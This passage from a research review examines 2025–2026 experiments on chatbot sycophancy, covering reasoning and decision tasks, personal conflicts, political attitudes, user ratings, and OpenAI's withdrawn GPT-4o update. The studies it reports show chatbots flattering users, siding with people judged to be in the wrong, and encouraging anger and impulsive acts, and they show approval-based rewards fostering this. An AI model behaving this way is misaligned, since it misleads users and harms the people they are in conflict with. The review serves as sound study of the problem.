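| Agreeable | The model's own choice, along with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% | Shown only in a graph |
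| Confirming | Chosen to fit both the real rule and the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Baseline | The model's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who got random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the baseline model. The difference was 23.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 34. Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

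The planned comparisons of discovery rates were less clear. Disconfirming examples led to more discoveries than confirming ones, but the difference of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. The disconfirming version did better than the baseline model by 8.2 points, which was significant only in a one-sided test (one that counts only differences in the predicted direction). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people learn more from examples chosen without regard to their guess, but only weak evidence that examples chosen to contradict the guess would help.

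The effect on confidence was much clearer. Confidence rose a little with confirming examples and fell by about 21 points with disconfirming ones. It also rose with the baseline model, even though only about one person in 17 found the rule. The formal model of misleading examples predicts this pattern, but the average rise was five points, far short of the near-certainty that the model's ideal user reaches.

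Random examples had drawbacks too. Confidence fell by more than half the scale, and seven in ten people still didn't find the rule. For most of them, independent evidence replaced a wrong answer with doubt. This is still an improvement, since people who know they don't have the answer can keep looking, but a satisfaction survey might not show it.

Random examples may have worked so much better than disconfirming ones because a disconfirming example can rule out the current guess but leave similar ones standing. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", Batista and Griffiths give 2, 8, 14 as a possible disconfirming sequence. These numbers are still increasing and evenly spaced, so the person can move on to another rule that is too narrow. A jumbled sequence such as 40, 12, 26 would rule out every rule that requires increasing or evenly spaced numbers. Batista and Griffiths did not test this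 explanation.

The experiment found no sign that the baseline model did better than a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. However, the paper calls the two versions statistically equivalent, which is too strong a claim for their discovery rates, the share of people who found the rule. The test counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and both discovery rates were below 11.9%. Even if nobody had found the rule with the confirming chatbot, it could have passed as equivalent to the baseline.

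In the random arm, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming arm. People who were stuck may have been the most likely to leave, which would make random examples look better than they were. But dropout alone could not explain the main result. Even if 16% of the random arm had also given no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the arm's discovery rate would fall only to about 25%, still four times the baseline model's.

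The random arm is also an unusual comparison because its examples came from a prepared list. It shows what people can do with independent evidence, not what a less sycophantic chatbot would have given them. An arm without AI would be hard to design for this task because somebody has to supply the new sequences.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann did include an arm without AI. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions that economists often study. They might divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate a taxpayer's bill, or choose how much of $3 to give to a stranger. In most tasks, their decision could affect their pay.

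Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then made three or four of their decisions under each of three conditions: without a chatbot, after talking to a baseline model, and after talking to a more sycophantic version. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes. Each opened with a prepared message that described the decision and the person's leaning, and participants rarely edited it.

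Conlon and Schwardmann's main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The gap grows if a chatbot pushes everyone further in the direction they already leaned. It was measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's choices on a task usually vary. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations.

| Compared with no chatbot (standard deviations) | Baseline model | More sycophantic version |
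|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposite-leaning people's choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Size of errors on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty of having chosen well, on tasks without a right answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gap in confidence that the right choice was on the side people had leaned towards | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The baseline model closed about a fifth of the gap, even though 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. Both sides moved by about the same amount. The estimated effect narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, valuing two bags of coffee, showed even marginally significant widening.

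With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the person's leaning, and nearly all of the convergence disappeared. Choices did not end up significantly closer together or further apart than without a chatbot. So the extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice but did not drive people's choices to extremes.

The results for confidence were less reassuring. After talking to the more sycophantic version, people who had leaned in opposite directions were further apart in how sure they were that their own side was right. Critics of sycophancy fear this divergence, and it appeared in people's beliefs before it appeared in their choices. People who make the same decision with more conviction may be harder to persuade later, although the experiment did not follow anyone up.

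Extra sycophancy also made people more certain that they had chosen well on tasks where nobody could check. It is unclear whether the extra sycophancy reduced accuracy on the seven tasks with a right answer. The two versions had similar effects on errors in the simplest analysis. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the more sycophantic version's benefit shrank to 0.04 and was no longer significant, while the baseline model's stayed at 0.12, but the difference between them was only marginally significant.

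Two people who both adopt a chatbot's suggestion will move closer together whether the suggestion is good or bad, so convergence does not always mean improvement. Twenty-three of the 30 tasks had no right answer, but accuracy improved on the other seven, which is better evidence that the advice helped. Conlon and Schwardmann also found more convergence in conversations where the model stated more facts or gave a number near the right answer, which suggests that people were learning something. These are correlations within the experiment, so other differences between the conversations could explain them.

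People who chatted for longer did not converge more, and neither did people whose chatbot asked them more questions. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the conversation gave people time to think, while the arm without AI had no equivalent pause.

### What researchers expected and what people wanted

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most of them (84.7%) correctly expected the baseline model to be sycophantic. But 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic model would push people's choices further apart, and only 10.0% predicted convergence as strong as the experiment found.

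For this comparison, the estimated convergence was 0.13 standard deviations rather than 0.22, because three of the tasks had only two options and the survey questions on those tasks were about people's certainty. The survey also mentioned sycophancy just before the forecasting questions, which may have encouraged pessimistic forecasts. Even so, few experts would have predicted both a flattering chatbot and converging choices.

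Participants did not want more sycophancy than the baseline model offered. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference was only marginally significant. They clearly preferred GPT-5.2, the newer of the two underlying models, to GPT-4o.

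These differences are tiny, and they don't mean that people want candour. Naveed and Fain found that people gave lower ratings to a version that put accuracy first. Both results would make sense if users like about as much agreement as current chatbots provide. A company that trained its models on users' ratings would then have little reason to make them more or less sycophantic.

The baseline model was fairly typical of the market. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, though about three-quarters were less one-sided than the baseline model. The researchers found no trend towards more or less sycophancy since 2024.

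### A test of the model alone that did predict something

The same opening messages can be used to test the model without participants. Conlon and Schwardmann generated the chatbots' first replies and calculated what share of the arguments supported the user's leaning. They compared this share with the effect of the real conversations on people's choices in each task. Choices converged by about 0.07 standard deviations less for every ten-point increase in the share.

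This is some of the better evidence that researchers can learn about the pair by testing the model. The test closely resembled the real conversations because most participants sent the prepared message unchanged. It also measured the content of the reply. In the full conversations, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the model's general agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. The number-rule experiment is consistent with this, since people were no less likely to find the rule when the model praised them than when they used the baseline model.

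The correlation combines the baseline model with the version instructed to be more sycophantic, so part of it reflects the difference between those two arms. It also compares tasks and instructions, not a wide range of models. Nobody has tested whether a model with a less one-sided first reply would bring people's choices closer together by the predicted amount.

### Better than nothing, worse than it could be

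The table below lists the comparison arms in these three experiments and in two others with scored outcomes.

| Experiment | No AI | Baseline model | Model with instructions to agree | More independent help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Chatbot with notes based on the solutions |
| Batista and Griffiths | No | Yes | Yes | Random examples |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
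| Naveed and Fain | No | Yes | Yes | Chatbot with instructions to put accuracy first |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |

No experiment has all four arms. Only one can show whether people are better off with an agreeable chatbot than without AI, but it cannot show how much better a more independent chatbot would have been. The experiments with more independent help can make the second comparison but not the first.

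In the invented example of 100 questions, the same chatbot can produce both kinds of result. The user scored 60 alone, 70.5 with the agreeable model, which gave way half the time, and 81 with the firmer one. Comparing the agreeable model with no AI would show a gain of 10.5 questions, while comparing it with the firmer model would show a loss of 10.5. Both results would be correct, but each would measure the chatbot's effect only relative to the chosen baseline.

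Some of the same pattern may be hidden in the decision experiment. The extra instruction raised the share of supporting arguments by about 15 percentage points and reduced convergence by 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, an even-handed chatbot, with half its arguments on each side, would bring people's choices about 0.36 standard deviations closer together, instead of the baseline model's 0.22. This extrapolation is rough because the instruction also changed the chatbot's tone, but it suggests that the baseline model could have helped people considerably more.

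Which comparison matters depends on the decision. Someone wondering whether to ask a chatbot about their savings needs to know how they would do without it, which might mean deciding alone, searching the web or asking a friend. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know how people do with each of them. Measuring deference failures requires a third comparison, with a model that doesn't know the user's view, and a chatbot that causes many of these failures can still be worth using.

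These results don't show that an agreeable chatbot always beats no AI. With the agreeing chatbot, the average change in students' programs was near zero, but results varied so much that some students must have made their programs worse, although they might have done so alone as well. In the number task, people who used the baseline model became more confident but did not often find the rule. If they had stopped after their first guess, most of them would have been just as wrong but slightly less confident. Whether the added confidence counts as harm depends on what they would have done next.

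### Other experiments from 2026

Two further experiments fit this account but are weak evidence for it. In the survival-ranking experiment by Koyuturk and colleagues, everyone used the same model. The two groups differed only in their training, which had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have done better with another adviser or with none.

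*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared AI advice, human advice and no advice. Neither kind of advice changed what people did when money was at stake. Average confidence in the decision was 82.7 with AI advice, 83.4 with human advice and 78.7 with none, and these differences were not significant either.

This apparent conflict with the decision experiment may only reflect sample size. The analysis of confidence covered 423 people. If the three groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, while the baseline model in the decision experiment moved each side by about a tenth of one. The human-advice arm is still useful, since the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often another person, who may be sycophantic too.

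Studies like this can also miss an effect by averaging across all participants. In the decision experiment, the baseline model moved one group down by 0.11 standard deviations and the other up by 0.10, so anyone who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the advice did nothing.

### What the comparison arms don't explain

Different comparison arms can explain much of the disagreement, but it is still puzzling that a baseline model from the same company, at about the same time, seemed so unhelpful in the number task and so useful in the decision tasks.

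The most likely reason is that the chatbots could help in different ways. A chatbot discussing a tax bill can do the arithmetic or mention a forgotten state tax, which is useful even if it also flatters the user. In the number task, the chatbot could help only by giving a revealing example, and a sycophantically chosen example was not revealing. If this is right, sycophancy should do the most damage when people depend on a chatbot to select evidence, and less when they need a fact or a calculation. No experiment has varied the kind of help while keeping everything else the same.

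It is also unclear how people can allow for sycophancy they don't notice. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants expected some slant and discounted it, yet most of the students in the debugging experiment could not tell a chatbot that agreed with them from one that corrected them. Perhaps people discount what all chatbots say out of habit, without judging each one. They would then cope with ordinary sycophancy but not with an unusually sycophantic model, which fits the loss of convergence in the decision experiment. But that experiment did not ask people how much slant they expected, so this explanation is a guess.

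Researchers could add the missing arm fairly easily by deleting the sentence about the user's leaning from the decision experiment's prepared message in a random half of the conversations. The comparison would be imperfect because some people would reveal their leaning later anyway. But the model, task and tone would stay the same, so any difference in people's final choices would come from whether the prepared message included their leaning.

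## Experiments on personal conflicts and opinions

People also ask chatbots about matters that have no answer key, such as whether they treated a friend badly or whether gun laws are too strict. When researchers can't say which answer is worse, they can't count deference failures directly, so they use substitute measures. Most of these only work if the user is in the wrong.

### Five substitutes for a right answer

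Suppose a woman refuses to lend her brother her car because he has been drinking. He loses his temper, they stop speaking, and she asks a chatbot whether she was unfair. She wasn't, so a chatbot that takes her side gives the right answer. Five common measures would score that answer as follows:

| Measure | What counts as harm | Result when the chatbot rightly takes her side |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of a crowd | The chatbot sides with someone most people think was wrong | No harm, which is correct |
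| Willingness to repair the relationship | The user becomes less willing to apologize or change | Harm, if she no longer plans to apologize |
| Extremity of attitude | The user's view moves further from the middle of the scale | Harm, if she goes from "mostly right" to "entirely right" |
| Certainty | The user becomes surer | Harm, unless researchers know how sure she ought to be |
| Later social behaviour | The user sees less of other people or enjoys their company less | Harm, even if avoiding her brother for a week is sensible |

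Only the crowd gets this case right, but it can get others wrong. It usually hears only one side of the story, and its verdict depends on local norms about what people owe their relatives. The second measure also combines making peace with apologizing, though the sister could phone her brother the next day to make peace without apologizing for keeping the keys.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by hearing from both sides. Suppose the sister thinks she deserves 20% of the blame for the quarrel and her brother thinks she deserves 60%. After each consults a chatbot, her estimate falls to 10% and his rises to 70%. He has moved away from the truth if her true share is below 60%, and she has if it is above 20%. Any possible share meets at least one of these conditions, so researchers can tell that at least one sibling is now further from the truth without deciding who was right. The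 same reasoning applies to two political camps and supports Conlon and Schwardmann's use of the gap between people with opposite leanings.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known study of personal advice, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), relies mainly on the crowd's judgement and on participants' willingness to repair a conflict. It first tested 11 models without human participants, counting how often each explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

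| Prompts | Number | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48 points higher |
| Reddit posts whose authors the forum judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Descriptions of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

A Reddit user asked whether it was acceptable to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. In the top-voted reply, another user explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to The Decoder.

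Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a ratio can't be calculated where the human rate is zero. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes it as though it were a ratio, which makes the gap sound smaller than it was. On general advice, models seem to have endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

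The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum's verdict went against the poster. Individual commenters would sometimes have disagreed with the forum. Because every poster in this set was supposedly wrong, a model that condemned everybody would get a perfect score.

The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit side. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that the findings still held when implicit approval was counted too. It notes that the human answers, which came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, probably reflect American norms.

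### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be wrong but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologizing or changing their behaviour.

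| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right (affirming minus disapproving) | Willingness to make amends (affirming minus disapproving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for a single exchange. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. A warm tone did not significantly change participants' judgements of the conflict. Affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

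The effects were smaller in real conflicts, where people knew the whole story and had often had time to form a view. The published percentages imply that average willingness to make amends in that experiment was about 4.9 with the disapproving chatbot and 4.4 with the affirming one. Even the people whom the chatbot affirmed were, on average, slightly more willing than not to make amends.

A good result is also harder to define for the real conflicts, because nobody had judged them and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants must have been in the right. If the disapproving chatbot talked them into an apology they didn't owe, that was a deference failure on the user's side, but the experiment would count it as a benefit.

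All three experiments compared an affirming AI with one that disapproved of the user, and none included a neutral chatbot or a group that received no advice. Cheng and colleagues write that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than if they had never asked, but their experiments can't test this. The difference between the groups could arise because affirmation made people surer of themselves, because disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both.

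Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral arm because they found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The affirming chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so that arm was realistic. The experiment therefore gives a reasonable estimate of what would change if an ordinary chatbot started disapproving, but not of how an ordinary chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have thought the matter over alone.

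A later experiment found fewer effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report that 1,099 people used either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot to think about conflicts with other people. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both this paper and the earlier one.

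The two results are compatible, since blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. But they suggest that much of the difference in the *Science* experiments may have come from the disapproval. Whether that makes sycophancy less worrying depends on the user. Someone who behaved badly needs to be told so, and a neutral reply that they take as approval is almost as bad for them as praise, while neither does much harm to the sister with the car keys.

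A fairer comparison would use the model's independent answer. Researchers could describe the same conflict to the model in the third person, without revealing which party was asking, and show the user its reply. The reply would be approving in some conflicts and disapproving in others. The experiment would then measure the harm from taking the user's side, instead of the difference between two chatbots whose verdicts were fixed in advance.

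### Political opinions

Experiments on politics have had better comparison arms. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. There were four versions of the conversation:

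- a baseline model with no special instructions
- a model with instructions to validate the person's view
- a disagreeable model with instructions to question that view
- a control conversation about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The conversation about pets is close to having no AI advice but, unlike skipping the conversation, takes a similar amount of time.

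*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the models instructed to validate made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable models reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control conversation. The baseline model did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted it would.

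Without the control conversation, the experiment would have shown only a difference of about five points between an agreeable and a disagreeable chatbot. Readers might have attributed all of it to sycophancy, when nearly half came from the disagreeable chatbot. Comparing two instructed chatbots can therefore be misleading, though this result doesn't tell us how the effect divides in personal conflicts.

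The baseline result also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot did not move people with opposite leanings further apart. A brief conversation with an ordinary chatbot doesn't seem to polarize people on average, but a conversation with a chatbot instructed to validate them can, though the changes were small.

In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or challenged the person. Chatbots that gave one-sided facts supporting the person's view made attitudes more extreme than chatbots that gave facts opposing it. There was no such difference between validating and challenging when the chatbots gave no facts. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results match the decision experiment, where the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices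 better than flattery did.

Whether greater extremity is a failure depends on what is true. Someone who mildly supports a good policy and comes to support it strongly has improved, at least if the evidence was sound. Extremity can also miss large changes if it is measured as distance from the middle of the scale. A person who moves from 70 to 30 on a 100-point scale has reversed their opinion but is as extreme as before. The measure is more informative when supporters and opponents both become more extreme, because the two groups then move apart and at least one must be moving in the wrong direction.

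Rathje and colleagues also found that people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to sycophantic chatbots. The accuracy of these ratings can be checked only for the group as a whole, because any one person may be above average but a representative group can't be. A rise in the whole group's ratings is therefore a rise in error. This result may not be robust, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on a similar measure after three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one.

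### Friends and family after three weeks

The three-week experiment is the main evidence on later social behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-4o. Models tend to be agreeable by default, so the researchers made the neutral chatbot by adding a step that removed validating language from the first draft of each reply. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly situations where they had done or were considering something unwise.

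People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family as a source of advice. However, they spent about as much time with other people and did not feel significantly less understood by them.

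The researchers suggest that satisfaction fell because the chatbot became a standard of comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by humans than by AI, by 0.56 points, while the gap was 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic chatbot. A statistical analysis linked this smaller gap to lower satisfaction, but the researchers didn't vary the gap separately, so other explanations remain possible.

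The evidence that human company feels more effortful comes from a different experiment. In it, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) than those who used the neutral one. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough. Nobody went on to have the imagined conversation, which might have gone better than they expected.

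These effects are small, and it is unclear how much they would grow over months of use. The researchers measured satisfaction weekly, but the group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys. The fall in satisfaction is therefore relative to people who used a neutral chatbot, and we don't know whether people would have been more satisfied with no chatbot.

Lower satisfaction may also be accurate, as when someone realizes that a friend never listens. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have had equally good friends on average. If the groups judge those friends differently, they can't both be right, though the experiment can't show which group is closer to the truth. The result is more useful as evidence that people's standards shifted than as a count of their mistakes.

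In this experiment too, the result depends on the comparison arm. People felt more certain of their views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than after talking to the neutral one.

### What users' ratings detect

User ratings of advice are also an imperfect measure, although they are easy to collect and come from the person whose life the advice affects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than disapproving ones and were 13% more likely to want to use the same source again. Naveed and Fain's participants likewise gave their lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction to the version that put accuracy first.

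But users don't simply like agreement. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels:

| Level | How the reply treats the user's view |
|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or corrects it |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Supports it politely, within limits |
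| Sycophantic | Takes the user's side and praises them |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses the view completely and glorifies it |

People saw more sycophancy at each higher level. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one and then fell. Warmth usually followed a similar pattern, but in private relationship quarrels it rose again at the highest level. People may therefore accept more flattery when they are hurt.

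This pattern helps explain why studies disagree about whether people trust sycophantic chatbots. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, so they might have seen a rise in trust even if people would have trusted a moderately supportive reply more than either. Yu and Rau's participants read prepared replies to invented conflicts, and people probably recognize flattery more easily when it is about someone else's conduct than when it is about their own.

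The kind of sycophancy matters as well as the amount. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. From these ratings, they developed a questionnaire with eight items in three groups. In the second and third of their studies, the groups had very different relationships with trust:

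| Part of the scale | Example item | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery" | −0.26 and −0.34 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24 and 0.25 |

Readers could easily tell when a chatbot was agreeing. In the second study, they rated the sycophantic chatbots 4.46 out of 5 for uncritical agreement and the less sycophantic ones 2.70. Flattery lowered their trust in a chatbot and enthusiasm raised it, but uncritical agreement, the behaviour most likely to leave a mistake in place, had no relationship with trust.

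The scale can't separate deserved from undeserved agreement either. A chatbot that rightly supported the sister with the car keys, without questioning her assumptions, would score high for uncritical agreement. Yu and Rau's questionnaire comes closer, with an item on whether the AI would have agreed "even if my actions were clearly in the wrong". That is the important question, but a user who has seen one reply can only guess the answer. Researchers can find out by giving the model a version of the story in which the user is wrong.

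*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's agreement and friendliness separately. In the experiment, 224 people each discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots gave both sides throughout, and two gave only the points that supported the user's view. In each pair, one chatbot praised the user warmly and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

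| | Both sides | Only the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Warm and praising tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |

One-sided agreement seemed insincere when it came with praise, but in a neutral tone it seemed more authentic than a balanced answer. Sun and Wang's analysis links authenticity to trust, so people may trust a neutral-sounding chatbot that leaves out the other side more than they should. One-sided chatbots also irritated people less than balanced ones did.

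The evidence for this interaction is modest. The effect was statistically significant but small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the warm chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The link to trust is also indirect, since it depends on a statistical path through perceived authenticity. Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall, but opinion was almost evenly divided in a pretest, so supporters and sceptics could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

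### Why approval cannot stand in for benefit

Users judge advice about a quarrel by their own view of the quarrel, which the advice may have shaped. If a chatbot wrongly persuades someone that they did nothing wrong, they will naturally think its assessment was fair, and the more completely it misleads them, the less reason they have to give it a low rating. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and some of Cheng and colleagues' participants described affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

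Ratings are more informative when people can discover the chatbot's mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with factual answers. Those with a sycophantic chatbot relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. People rarely get such quick feedback on how they handled a quarrel. The sister may not learn whether her brother has forgiven her until months after she has rated the chatbot.

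Participants trusted the same replies more and rated them higher when Cheng and colleagues labelled them as human rather than AI. But the label made no significant difference to how much the replies affected participants' view of the conflict, so a low trust rating is not evidence that someone has discounted the advice.

People may like a chatbot for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say they chose it because it understood them best, but no more likely to say they chose it because it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objectivity.

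Feeling understood is a benefit in itself. Someone who has just lost a job may need comfort before criticism, and people will stop using a chatbot they find unbearable, so it can't correct them. But in the three-week experiment, the good feeling didn't lead to the benefits that usually come with support from other people. The sycophantic chatbot did not make participants more intellectually humble or help them feel better understood by others, and it did no more for their emotional well-being than the neutral or challenging one. Researchers should therefore record comfort as a separate outcome, not as evidence of good judgement.

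User approval also doesn't measure how the conversation affects the other person in the quarrel. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologize for a real wrong, much of the harm falls on the friend who was owed the apology, and that friend doesn't rate the conversation. Even a perfect measure of the user's own welfare would miss that harm.

The problem gets worse if developers train or select models by user approval. In 2025, OpenAI released an update after seeing what it called "positive signals" from users who had tried it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and later withdrew it for excessive flattery. Removing obvious flattery would not solve the problem. Sun and Wang's results and the Social Sycophancy Scale suggest that users penalize heavy praise but not one-sided agreement in a plain tone. A developer who followed user ratings closely could therefore end up with a chatbot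 that flatters less but misleads just as much.

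## Evidence from real conversations

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the questions and the conversations ended within minutes. In ordinary use, people ask about whatever they want, sometimes talk to the same chatbot for months, and face the consequences. Records of this use can reveal harm that is too rare or too slow for an experiment to detect, or too serious for researchers to cause on purpose.

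However, a chat log reliably contains only one of the four answers researchers need, the one the model gave after hearing the user's view. Users may not say what they believed at the start, and they rarely come back to report what they did. Researchers could often get the model's independent answer afterwards, but they can't find out what the same person would have done after talking to a firmer chatbot or a friend.

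### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

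The update had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some felt it was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
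| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, and usage | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it went with the users.

The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, the A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because its results depended partly on the kind of user feedback that had helped cause it.

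An A/B test gives some users the new version while others keep the old one, so this one had the real users, self-chosen questions and comparison group that researchers would want. It failed because it measured only whether users approved. If the new version talked someone into quitting their job and they gave it a thumbs up, the test counted that as a success. A test that records only users' approval can't show how well the human-AI pair did, even if the users are real.

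OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to give expert testers more weight, add an optional early testing phase, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a form of approval. None of these changes measures users' decisions, and neither statement gives figures for how many people the update harmed.

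### The same model with different users

OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a general effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries.

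The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without these histories. In some runs, the model received the whole conversation. In others, it received a memory profile, a short summary of the kind commercial chatbots keep about their users. The researchers adapted the method Cheng and colleagues had used on Reddit conflicts, in which a second model judges whether a reply finds any fault with the user.

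With a memory profile, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with replies that had no history. Llama 4 Scout's agreement did not change significantly with a profile but rose by 25% with the full conversation. GPT-5.1's agreement did not change significantly with either.

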